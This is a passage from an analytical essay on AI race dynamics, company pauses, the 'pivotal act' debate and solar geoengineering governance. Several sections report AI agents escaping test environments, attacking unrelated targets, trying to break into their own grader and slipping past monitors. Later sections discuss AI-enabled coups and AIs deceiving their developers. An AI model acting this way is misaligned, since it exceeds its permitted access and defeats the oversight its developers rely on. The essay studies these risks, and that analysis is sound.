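Profit-seeking companies would tolerate an uncomfortably high level of danger. Suppose that racing together would make each company's profits grow by 10% a year, and that safety research advances half as fast as AI could. Slowing AI to the pace of safety research would reduce profit growth to 5%. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that the companies would be better off holding back together only if racing carried a risk of disaster above about 5% a year. They would tolerate less risk if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

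Secrecy makes restraint harder in this game. A company that can hide its progress until it releases a product is more tempted to cheat, because it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge increases the danger, but in their model teams can respond to what they learn only by cutting safety at the start. When companies can respond to a rival's restraint by holding back too, each has a reason to let the others see what it is doing.

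### Whether careful developers are careful enough

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing a swarm of its AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

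Anthropic had similar failures. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* reports that in one security test, Claude got out of an environment the testers believed was sealed and reached the systems of three real companies. The UK's AI Security Institute has since documented other unauthorized actions online by Anthropic and OpenAI models. In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

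These incidents suggest that good intentions are not enough to keep b low. Both companies had safety teams and had written at length about losing control of AI. In several cases, the failure occurred during a test of the abilities they were worried about. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe.

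This argument assumes that other developers would do worse, but the incidents are poor evidence of whether they would. A company that searches its records and publishes what it finds will look more dangerous than one that doesn't search. A fair comparison would need outsiders to run the same tests on each developer's systems. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, have made a start with a pilot review at OpenAI, which found several weaknesses in the company's safeguards. One could have allowed agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two evaluators had not verified this.

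Being the most careful developer would not make Anthropic's models safe enough to build. Amodei says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks why anyone should expect Anthropic to notice in time. The promise would be more convincing if the company wrote down beforehand which results would make it stop, as the laboratory could before a year of tests.

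### Displacement and acceleration

A new Claude model doesn't prevent OpenAI, Google or a Chinese company from releasing its own. At most it takes some of their customers, staff and investment. The case for Anthropic therefore depends mainly on influence, and the main objection is that the work that gives it influence also speeds up the race.

Amodei writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, but acknowledges that being ahead also accelerates the field. In defense, he points to Anthropic's record, including times it gave up revenue or much of its lead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* mentions one of these times, when Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later said this had probably used up much of a lead of several months.

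thezvi replies that Anthropic is racing toward superintelligence in order to race to the top, which pushes its rivals to do both. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low. He also points to Amodei's admission that a company can influence others without being first. This seems to me the strongest part of the criticism, because it separates two things that Anthropic's argument tends to join. A company may need to be near the frontier to be taken seriously, but that doesn't show that it has to push the frontier forward.

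*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the assumption that a developer or country has no choice but to race. Supporters of racing usually treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper argues that racing increases several risks, that the prize may be smaller than it looks, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. If so, racing may not be in a developer's own interest. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies race only if they expect others to, which supports part of this objection. In the same model, the objection fails when the danger is low or when companies believe it is.

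There is also some evidence of influence. When Amodei proposed in September that AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a good idea and said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Altman also said that OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks, so it might have acted without the proposal. It is also much easier for a company to match the access a rival gives evaluators than to match its decision not to train a model.

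### What happened when companies held back

Several developers did hold something back in 2026, though none of them left the race.

| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of Mythos | February to June |
| Meta | Release of its Muse model | Several months |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, until October 1 |
| Anthropic | Start of training for its next model | At least six weeks, from November |

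OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after the September incident. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found before it resumed training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI also tightened its network restrictions and reported the flaws to the makers of the affected software.

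Anthropic delayed training as a precaution. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows its developers' intentions. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) adds that small-scale research continued, that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and related work, and that more than 100 others were to follow. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

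Rivals kept releasing models. *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta released two in October that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said had reached the frontier. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Companies plan and train such models over many months, so Meta and Google might have released theirs at the same time even if OpenAI and Anthropic had never slowed down. The releases therefore don't show that either company was taking advantage of the pauses. Anthropic itself released new versions of two models on November 9, during its training delay.

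We therefore can't tell from the pauses whether a long one would leave the field to careless developers. They do show that a company can hold back for weeks or months and stay competitive. Meta delayed Muse for several months, and its assistant still went to the top of Apple's app charts. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the day he announced the delay, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

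A more serious problem, according to the same blog, is that nobody outside Anthropic could check the delay. Only the company knew the original date, and only the company will decide when the work is good enough. The blog accepts that something was postponed, because Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in an October 26 filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. A rival deciding whether to slow down in return would want better evidence than that.

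### Pacing instead of stopping

AI developers have options between building at full speed and giving up, such as slowing down. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development. Amodei adopted the same phrase in September. He had seen little value in earlier proposals for a pause, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. He now believes that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

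His plan has three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who can check its training as well as its finished models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They may need government help to do this, because the law restricts some kinds of cooperation between competitors. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

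The order makes sense given the problem with Anthropic's conditional promises. A company that will follow strict standards only if it is confident that others are following them needs a way to gain that confidence, and embedded evaluators could provide one. They could also shorten how long a company can hide its progress, which matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model. So far the access seems to fall short of the promise. thezvi thinks the companies are doing something useful but have not given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets.

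In November Amodei also proposed a law aimed at recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. It would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors, so that people have time to study it. Anthropic is trying a voluntary version that lasts 14 days and exempts safety research. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the period could grow over time.

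Some critics think this is far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50, but changed the figure to 85 after reading about the 14 days. He thinks the driver needs to stop. If dangerous levels of capability were six generations of models away, a 14-day wait for each generation would add only 84 days. A 90-day wait for each would add about a year and a half, which is within the range Amodei himself thinks would help.

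Other critics object to the plan for the opposite reason. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, wrote that regulating the most advanced developers would let established firms write the rules and keep newcomers out. Anthropic would gain from that, and it listed its shares 11 days before Amodei published his November essay. That motive is a good reason to want independent evaluators, but it doesn't show that the company is wrong about the risk.

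Zuckerberg rejects the idea that companies need an agreement to slow down. He says each company has the responsibility and the incentive to do so when safety requires it, because customers won't use agents that ignore their instructions and courts can hold companies liable for harm. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, reports that Zuckerberg gave the example of Muse, which Meta delayed without asking anyone else to wait. He also supports independent evaluators and says Meta devotes most of its computing power to products rather than recursive self-improvement.

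His example is a useful answer to anyone who says that a company can't hold back alone. It is less convincing as a general policy. Customers notice when an assistant ignores instructions, but they have little reason to notice a small chance that it will cause a catastrophe for people who never bought it. Liability also has a limit, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies may still race even though a disaster costs a company all its future profits.

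If Meta is behind the other companies, they can still gain time for safety research by slowing down without Zuckerberg. When the leaders slow down, the most advanced AI in the world improves more slowly until someone catches up. Forlini describes a slowdown as only as effective as its weakest link, so that one refusal could mean no slowdown at all, but that is too strong when the company that refuses is behind. The size of the lead still limits the time gained, and Meta's October models suggest that its lag was already small.

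The limit also applies to countries. Amodei says American models usually lead Chinese ones by 6 to 12 months at most, and he wants to preserve that lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips. thezvi thinks the lead is larger. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. If American companies slowed down alone, they could delay the most dangerous systems only until Chinese companies caught up.

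## One group forcibly stopping everyone else

A company that slows down alone gains time only until its rivals catch up. It could gain much more time by using its lead to stop them. Writers on AI risk use "pivotal act" to mean a single large action by which one group tries to end a catastrophic risk for everyone. In the version they discuss most, the first group to build a safe and very powerful AI uses it to shut down every project that might build a dangerous one, with or without their consent.

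Such an act would supply the premise that AI developers' replacement arguments usually lack, because it really would displace the careless company.

### The argument for a pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the case in *AGI Ruin* (2022) for one group forcibly stopping the others. He starts by claiming that the leading developers can't remove the danger by declining to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. He expects that two years after the first developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the large developers held back together, they would delay this, but weaker developers would eventually gain the same ability unless progress in hardware and software stopped everywhere.

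Building a weak and harmless AI doesn't help either, because it leaves the next developer free to build a strong one. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a sponge, which is very safe but wouldn't stop a careless laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He concludes that while only one or a few groups have AGI, somebody must use it to take one very large action that prevents everyone else from building an unsafe version.

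Yudkowsky also argues that no mild action could achieve this. The other developers don't want anyone to stop them, and they are about as capable as the group that would try. If a mild action were enough, people could take it now without waiting for AI. The group would therefore need a system that can do what humans can't work out how to do, and a system that capable could kill everyone if its builders made a mistake. His usual example is destroying all the world's AI chips. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it only to indicate roughly how much power a pivotal act would take.

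The argument depends on a very high estimate of the background risk. Yudkowsky thinks that on the present course AI will almost certainly kill everyone, and he writes that he would accept an AI that performed a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people. Nobody who put the background risk at 5% could accept that backfire risk.

### Critch's objections

Two months earlier, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who also fears extinction from AI, had criticised the same plan in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), after hearing the argument for it from dozens of people. He accepts that if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe one, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. But he denies that the first group should therefore use its AI to attack the others. Long before the group can do that, he argues, it will probably have developed other surprising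 abilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible. Those people can then help bring in regulation. In his view, the argument for force works only if one company has to make every judgement and do all the work itself.

A reader replied under the post that supporters of pivotal acts aren't committing a fallacy but are much more pessimistic about whether evidence would move global institutions. The reader added that someone who can't persuade the United Nations gains nothing by saying that the matter is its job. The reader is right about the logic. If no institution will respond in time, the case for a pivotal act is much harder to reject, so the dispute is about whether one will.

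Another reader suggested that the first safe AI could protect people without stopping anyone. It could help develop vaccines against new viruses, or deter attacks by threatening to shut down any AI that tried to harm many people. This would fail if attacking is much easier than defending. The reader also conceded that a careful project might lose its lead, because safety takes time.

Critch thinks that planning a pivotal act does damage even if the group never gets to carry it out. The group has to hire people who will tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world, so other organizations stop trusting it. As it grows and people come and go, its members begin to distrust one another. If it does obtain a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves. Departing staff spread word of the plan, and rivals who fear for their property or physical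 safety take more risks to obtain the technology first.

A developer that expects the winner of a race to destroy its work has reason to think losing is nearly as bad as a disaster. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's racing model, teams that expect this of one another give up more safety.

A plan for a pivotal act can therefore do more harm than good. Suppose a group has a 10% chance of ever being able to carry out the act, which would then lower the total risk from 80% to 52%. On average, that chance lowers the risk by 2.8 percentage points. But the plan frightens others whether or not the group ever gets its chance, and if their fear raises the background risk by about 3 points, the plan does no good overall. Nobody knows the real size of this effect. Critch noted that the leading AI companies didn't seem to hold such plans, so he was predicting how rivals would react.

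He thinks humanity should develop ways of forcibly disabling hardware in an emergency, for example if an AI has escaped onto the internet or a country is developing AGI unsafely. But he objects to AI developers planning to do this themselves. An AGI that invades other people's property on its developer's behalf is especially dangerous, because it may be deceiving its developer into believing it is safe.

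### Spreading the change across institutions

Critch set out his alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). He agrees that humanity needs a large change of course, but doesn't think one group should make it in one step. His example is a much more secure internet, with a network of devices for shutting down equipment that appears to be running an out-of-control AI. It would be a pivotal act if one company imposed the network on everybody, but he would call it a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed part of it.

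Critch thinks a process is safer because the whole world doesn't change at once, and easier in one respect because nobody has to build an organization that alarms everyone else. He admits coordinating so many institutions would be very difficult and doesn't predict that they will succeed.

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that the network sounded less frightening than his own example only because Critch had left it vague. He asked who would run it, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. Another commenter, who has worked on hardware and software security, asked what would happen if the network was in the United States and located a rogue AI in China or Russia. If it was mistaken, it would have attacked another country over a false alarm.

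These questions show that spreading a change over many institutions reduces the coercion but doesn't remove it. A state that installs such devices on its own territory does so under its own laws, which its citizens can challenge. Only countries that refuse would face force from outside, whereas a pivotal act imposes force on every country, whether or not it would have agreed. Participants in a process can also inspect one another's parts of the system and withdraw if somebody misuses it, although a network that anyone can leave may not stop the most determined developer.

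Rob Bensinger, then a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, worried more about delay. He expected careful projects to already be slower than careless ones, so each added committee made it more likely that the careful project would finish too late or cut corners to catch up. He also thought complicated plans made it harder to see which step was supposed to save the world and whether it would work. He welcomed the search for processes but didn't want people to rule out single acts in advance, because one might prove necessary.

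Bensinger illustrates the danger of delay with the American drug regulator, which blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic. This reduced the harm faulty tests could do, but he believes the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a rule against pivotal acts could make each AI project safer while leaving the world in more danger. That would be an error of omission, and a process that needs many governments to agree is prone to such errors because each government can refuse.

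### Whether governments would respond in time

The two sides agree that a pivotal act would be dangerous and that doing nothing would be too. They disagree mainly about how likely governments and other institutions are to respond if shown the evidence. How much this likelihood matters depends on the background risk.

Suppose a forcible act would halve the background risk but has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe itself, and the two risks are independent. Suppose also that governments would remove the danger completely if they responded in time. The table compares acting by force with relying on governments alone, and all the figures are invented.

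| Background risk | Total risk after a forcible act | Relying on governments is better if their chance of responding is above |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 0% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 80% | 52% | 35% |
| 95% | 58% | 39% |

Someone who puts the background risk below about 33% should reject the forcible act even if governments will certainly do nothing. For people who think the risk is very high, the answer depends mostly on how likely governments are to respond. It changes if that chance is 50% rather than 20%, but a background risk of 95% rather than 80% makes little difference.

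Estimates of that chance depend heavily on how much time there is. In a comment on Nate Soares's *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), Bensinger wrote that most hopes for governance seem to depend on about fifty years of living with human-level AI, with many visible accidents and time to correct mistakes. He expects perhaps one year, or at most five, between the first AI that matches top human scientists and the point at which no human can keep up. He bases this on Go, where programs went from losing to some professionals to beating all of them in less than a year.

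Another commenter thought fifty years was too pessimistic and pointed to arms control. Strategists largely worked out the ideas behind nuclear deterrence around 1960, and the superpowers turned them into an agreement in 1972. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in 1968, and states signed it four years later. New START, a 2010 treaty on nuclear weapons, took about two years.

These examples show that governments can move faster than Bensinger assumes, but they are less encouraging than they look. New START replaced an older treaty, so both sides already knew how to inspect each other's missiles. The 1972 nuclear agreement came a decade after the Cuban missile crisis frightened both governments. The ban on biological weapons had no inspection system and didn't stop the Soviet programme. Governments might reach a similar agreement on AI in time, and it might still fail to stop anybody.

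Events since then partly support each side. As Critch predicted, AI developers' own systems have produced evidence that alarmed many outsiders, and in 2026 some leading companies slowed down and asked for government help. But President Trump rejected a slowdown, so the evidence has persuaded developers more than it has persuaded the government that matters most to them.

Yudkowsky and Soares now appeal mainly to governments. In January 2024 MIRI announced it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought research on aligning AI was very unlikely to succeed in time. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international treaty against building superintelligence. States would monitor large collections of advanced chips and, as a last resort, use military force against data centres that broke the rules.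 That year MIRI's researchers also published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China.

They can favor a treaty without having become optimistic about governments. A pivotal act requires a powerful AI that its builders can trust, and they don't expect anybody to have one soon, so a treaty may seem the better of two unlikely options. The treaty also keeps the threat of force but gives it to states acting under published rules. That is close to Critch's position that humanity should be able to shut down dangerous AI projects, but that AI companies shouldn't be the ones planning to do it.

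### Giving the power back

Even a successful pivotal act would give the group that carried it out more power than any government has ever had. Soares responded to this objection in 2022. He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration, but since there isn't one, he thinks the job of preventing a catastrophe falls to whoever can do it. He agrees that a small group must not decide how the future goes, and says it should end the immediate danger and then hand the larger questions to some healthy process that leaves room for moral progress. To show what is at stake, he asks readers to imagine that the ancient Romans had been able to make their own morals permanent.

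Soares gives several reasons to expect the group to hand over its power. Once the danger has passed, there is no hurry, so people can study the options before committing to anything. The AI safety researchers he knows already assume that nobody should impose their own values on the world. He also thinks that a group able to build a safe AGI must be unusually competent and sane, which makes its members more likely to see why they should give up the power.

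This last reason is the weakest. Technical ability is different from restraint, and only some kinds of people would carry out a pivotal act. *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* argues that whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for law and cooperation than on how good their long-term goals are. A group that forcibly shuts down its rivals has already set aside some of that respect, whatever its goals.

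The selection effect can be large. Suppose 90% of the groups able to shut down their rivals would never want to keep the power, and one in ten of those would go ahead. Suppose the other 10% do want to keep it, and all of them would go ahead. Then 9% of all the groups would shut down their rivals without wanting to keep the power, and 10% would do so wanting to keep it. Slightly more than half of the forcible shutdowns would be takeovers.

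An outsider would find it hard to tell a benevolent group from one seeking power until it was too late. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about people who want power, but a benevolent group would also take several of the steps it describes, such as gaining sole access to the most capable AI, hiding how capable it is and perhaps sabotaging rival projects to extend their lead. Even the AI may not be able to tell what its users intend, since defensive and offensive work can look the same. For example, someone looking for a weakness in a computer system could be planning to repair it or to exploit it.

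Forethought also describes a hypothetical coup whose leader could tell himself at each step that he was preventing something worse. He directs a national AI project and fears that defence officials will turn the technology into weapons, so he has it made secretly loyal to himself. Later generations of the AI inherit this loyalty and end up running military robots. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with another country, the director has the robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

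The safeguards the three recommend would prevent many pivotal acts as well as coups. AI systems would follow the law and refuse to help with illegal cyber operations, several independent bodies would have access to the most powerful systems, and governments would oversee any work on weapons. A company that adopted these rules could no longer secretly prepare to shut down its competitors. Someone who thinks a pivotal act may be necessary would have to regard that as a drawback, but without such rules the public has to rely on the good character of whoever builds the most powerful systems first.

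A group that uses AI to seize control must trust the AI to carry out the seizure. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter points out that such a group can't easily use other people to keep the AI in check at the same time, so a disloyal system could take power for itself. This danger exists whatever the group's motives, and it is a reason to rate the risk of backfire much higher for a pivotal act than for an ordinary use of the same system.

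In an emergency, Roman officials could appoint a dictator with wide powers for up to six months. According to tradition, Cincinnatus defeated the enemy and went back to his farm after about two weeks. This system worked for centuries partly because other officials appointed the dictator and remained strong enough to make him leave. By 44 BC, no official could stop Julius Caesar from becoming dictator for life. After a successful pivotal act, there might also be no one left who could make the group keep a promise to give up power. *AI Safety Endgame Stories* recommends that most people who want to reduce AI risk avoid strategies that involve seeking power, and try to delay a catastrophe instead of ending the danger completely.

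### Necessity and just war

Law and ethics have tests for the use of force to prevent something worse. The legal defence of necessity can excuse someone who breaks the law to avoid a greater harm. The details vary between countries, but courts commonly ask whether the danger was imminent, whether there was a lawful alternative and whether the harm done was smaller than the harm avoided. The just-war tradition applies similar tests to states and adds that only a legitimate authority may start a war.

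During a fire in San Francisco in 1849, the city's chief magistrate, John Geary, had a house blown up to stop the flames from spreading. The owner sued because he could otherwise have saved more of his goods, but California's Supreme Court held that Geary didn't have to pay because he had acted out of necessity. A pivotal act would also destroy some people's property to protect everyone, but on a far larger scale. Geary's case differs in that the fire was already close, anyone in the street could see it, and he was a public official.

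The strictest standard of imminence in international law comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A project that might build a dangerous AI in two years doesn't meet this standard. Supporters of a pivotal act could reply that by the time the danger is instant, nobody will be able to stop it.

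The International Court of Justice has allowed for something like this reply. In 1997 it considered Hungary's claim that environmental dangers had made it necessary to abandon a dam project agreed with Czechoslovakia. The court said that even a distant peril can count as imminent if it is already certain and inevitable, but found the dangers Hungary described too uncertain. Yudkowsky's argument would pass this test if his near-certainty were justified. Most people who study AI risk give lower estimates, so a group that relied on his would be acting on a claim it couldn't prove to the people it was about to attack.

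The principle of last resort requires the group to try persuasion first if it has time. In the example with an 80% background risk, acting at once leaves a total risk of 52%. Suppose there is a 20% chance that governments would respond if the group showed them its evidence, and that the group could still act by force if they didn't. If waiting were safe, asking first would lower the total risk to about 42%. Asking first is still better unless there is more than about an 18% chance that another project will cause a catastrophe in the meantime. But asking also warns everyone the group might later act against, and governments that refuse to regulate AI might still be quick to confiscate the group's system.

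Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, arguing that it had to strike before the reactor started operating. The United Nations Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The bombing destroyed the reactor, but some historians who have studied Iraqi sources argue that it led Saddam Hussein to commit far more people and money to a secret weapons programme. Critch fears this kind of reaction from rival AI developers. A pivotal act would be meant to make such a recovery impossible, so it would have to be far more thorough than a single air raid and keep working for years.

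Proportionality does little to restrain a group that expects extinction, because almost any lesser harm looks small in comparison. Even the 20% backfire risk in the example counts as proportionate if the background risk is high enough. The requirement to do no more damage than necessary restrains such a group more. Most of the world's AI chips run services that threaten nobody, and a group that disabled all of them to stop a few reckless projects would need to explain why it couldn't have been more selective.

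Many courts also refuse the necessity defence to someone who helped create the danger, and international law applies a similar rule to states. This would be a problem for an AI company that spent years competing to build the technology and then cited the resulting race as its reason for attacking its competitors, because it would have helped cause that race.

Authority is the hardest condition for a private group to meet. In 1884 an English court tried two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens, who had killed and eaten a cabin boy after nearly three weeks adrift. They argued that all of them would otherwise have died. Lord Coleridge rejected the defence and asked, "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" He was troubled that the men who stood to gain from the killing had also judged it necessary. A group that carried out a pivotal act would be in the same position, since it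 would judge the danger, choose the remedy and end up holding the power.

Nobody needs official permission to save a stranger from a murderer, and a defender of a pivotal act could make the same argument for it. The group's lack of authority would also count for less if every government had collapsed or refused to look at overwhelming evidence. But the right to defend others is easiest to accept when the attack is visible and the force is used against the attacker. A pivotal act would use force against thousands of people writing software, most of whom would never have harmed anyone, because of something one of them might build later.

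## Solar geoengineering as a worked case

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. Researchers have calculated more of the harms of acting and of holding back for it than for the earlier cases, where the vaccine laboratory's figures are invented and estimates of the danger from AI are mostly informed guesses. Unlike a group carrying out a pivotal act, a country could do this without attacking anyone's property, but it would change every other country's climate along with its own.

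### A haze in the stratosphere

The best-known method is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would release sulfur dioxide in the stratosphere to form a haze of tiny reflective particles. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, notes that Mount Pinatubo cooled the Earth's surface by about 0.5 °C in the year or two after it erupted in 1991. An artificial haze would need to block only about 1% of incoming sunlight.

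Weitzman cites a 2012 estimate that offsetting this century's expected warming would cost about $8 billion a year. He concludes that any determined country with a medium-sized economy could do this alone if nobody stopped it. Cutting emissions is far more expensive and works slowly because, as a rough rule, about 70% of the extra carbon dioxide would still be in the air a century after all emissions ended.

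Probably fewer countries could carry out solar geoengineering than could pay for it. The aircraft would have to keep flying for decades in full view of other governments, which could impose sanctions or use force. *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (Salata Institute, 2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to gain control of the Earth's temperature. Perhaps only a handful of powerful states could therefore act, which would make the unilateralist's curse milder than the low price suggests.

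### Deaths avoided and deaths caused

In *Impact of solar geoengineering on temperature-attributable mortality*, Harding, Vecchi and colleagues (2024) give a central estimate that using geoengineering to cool the world by 1 °C in 2080 would prevent more than 400,000 deaths a year. This assumes the world would otherwise be 2.5 °C warmer than before industrialization. They combined a climate model with records from 40 countries of how death rates change with temperature.

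They compared this with an earlier estimate of the deaths that sulfur particles would cause by polluting the air and thinning the ozone layer, which lets in more ultraviolet light. That estimate was 26,000 a year for 1 °C of cooling in 2040. The two figures apply to different years and populations, so the table gives them as rates.

| Effect of 1 °C of cooling | Change in yearly deaths per 100,000 people | 90% range |
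|---|---|---|
| Heat and cold | 4 fewer | 23 fewer to 10 more |
| Air pollution and ozone loss | 0.3 more | 0.2 fewer to 0.8 more |
| Both together | 4 fewer | 23 fewer to 11 more |

In the central estimates, the benefits of cooling exceed these risks by about 13 to 1. But using the full ranges, Harding and colleagues found only a 61% chance that the benefits would be greater. Almost all the uncertainty is about the temperature effect. Even if the particles harmed nobody, there would be only about a 65% chance that cooling would save lives.

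The results also depend on assumptions about income and adaptation. Harding and colleagues assume that people in 2080 are richer and have adapted to whatever climate they live in, so heat kills fewer of them. With neither assumption, the cooling would prevent 21 deaths per 100,000 instead of 4. Their main simulation also dims the sun instead of adding particles to the air. In a second model that does simulate the particles, the net result was 2 more deaths per 100,000 in the 2040s but 8 fewer by the end of the century. In an earlier version of the work, Keith and Harding compared cooling with a high-emissions future and found benefits about a hundred times the risks. The ratio of benefits to risks depends on the scenario, so a group that quotes only one ratio is also choosing a scenario.

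Cooling would lower death rates for about 65% of the world's people, mostly in hot, poor regions, and raise them for the other 35%, because cold also kills. For each degree of cooling, Delhi would have 4 fewer deaths per 100,000 people and Boston 14 more. The 400,000 is a net figure, from which Harding and colleagues have subtracted the extra deaths from cold. But someone who thinks causing harm is worse than allowing it, and so gives caused deaths a weight above 1, would have to apply that weight to the deaths from cold as well as those from pollution. For them, the ratio of 13 to 1 is too high.

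### What the figures leave out

Harding and colleagues say that their comparison is far from complete and that a favourable ratio would not be enough to justify going ahead. The comparison leaves out several risks of inaction, including rising seas, failed harvests and the chance that warming sets off an abrupt change in the climate. It also leaves out at least three large dangers of acting.

If the particles cool one hemisphere more than the other, they shift the belt of heavy rain around the equator that many farmers depend on. Harding and colleagues assume that any politically stable programme would keep the hemispheres in balance. A single country acting in a hurry might not, so their estimate describes the kind of cooling that a country acting alone is least likely to provide.

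Cooling could also stop suddenly. The haze lasts only a year or two, while the greenhouse gases it was masking stay and keep accumulating. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) describes a termination shock, in which war or financial collapse halts the flights and decades of hidden warming return quickly. At 0.2 °C per decade, 1 °C of warming takes fifty years, which gives ecosystems and farms some time to adjust. After a sudden stop, most of that warming could return within about ten years.

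The low price makes termination somewhat less likely, because another country could take over the flights while some of the haze remained. Taking over would be harder if one company or state had kept its methods secret, or if the same disaster had disabled every country able to help.

Finally, countries could fight over the temperature. If a country's monsoon failed, its government might blame a neighbour's aircraft, whether or not they were responsible, and nobody could easily prove it wrong.

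Preventing 400,000 deaths a year for fifty years would save about 20 million lives. If a war or a termination shock would kill a billion people, making it 2 percentage points more likely over the same period would cancel that benefit. The same arithmetic favours cooling if it makes an equally deadly climate disaster less likely. Harding and colleagues don't estimate either effect, though either could outweigh everything in the table.

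### The country that wants the most cooling

Even if some cooling would be good, countries would disagree about how much. Economists call a country a free rider if it leaves expensive emission cuts to others. Weitzman calls the opposite problem free driving, where cooling is so cheap that any country can provide it, and the one that wants the most sets the temperature for everyone. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, except that the countries may agree about every fact and differ only in how much cooling would be good for them.

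In Weitzman's model, cooling is free and nobody can undo it. Each country i has a preferred amount, xᵢ, and loses something for every degree above or below it. Without any rule, a country that wants more than the others have provided simply adds the difference, so the total ends up at

y = the largest xᵢ.

Suppose five countries with equal populations want 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 °C of cooling. For each country, every degree above the amount it wants counts as a loss of 3, and every degree below as a loss of 1.

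| Cooling | Loss from too much | Loss from too little | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 °C | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 1 °C | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 1.5 °C | 9 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 2 °C | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The best amount of cooling is 0.5 °C, but the fifth country will cool the planet by 2 °C, which is exactly what it wants and more than the other four want. Together, the countries would have been much better off with no cooling.

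### A majority set by the stakes

Weitzman proposes a vote in which the required majority reflects how bad each kind of mistake is. To increase the cooling, its supporters would need a share of the votes equal to

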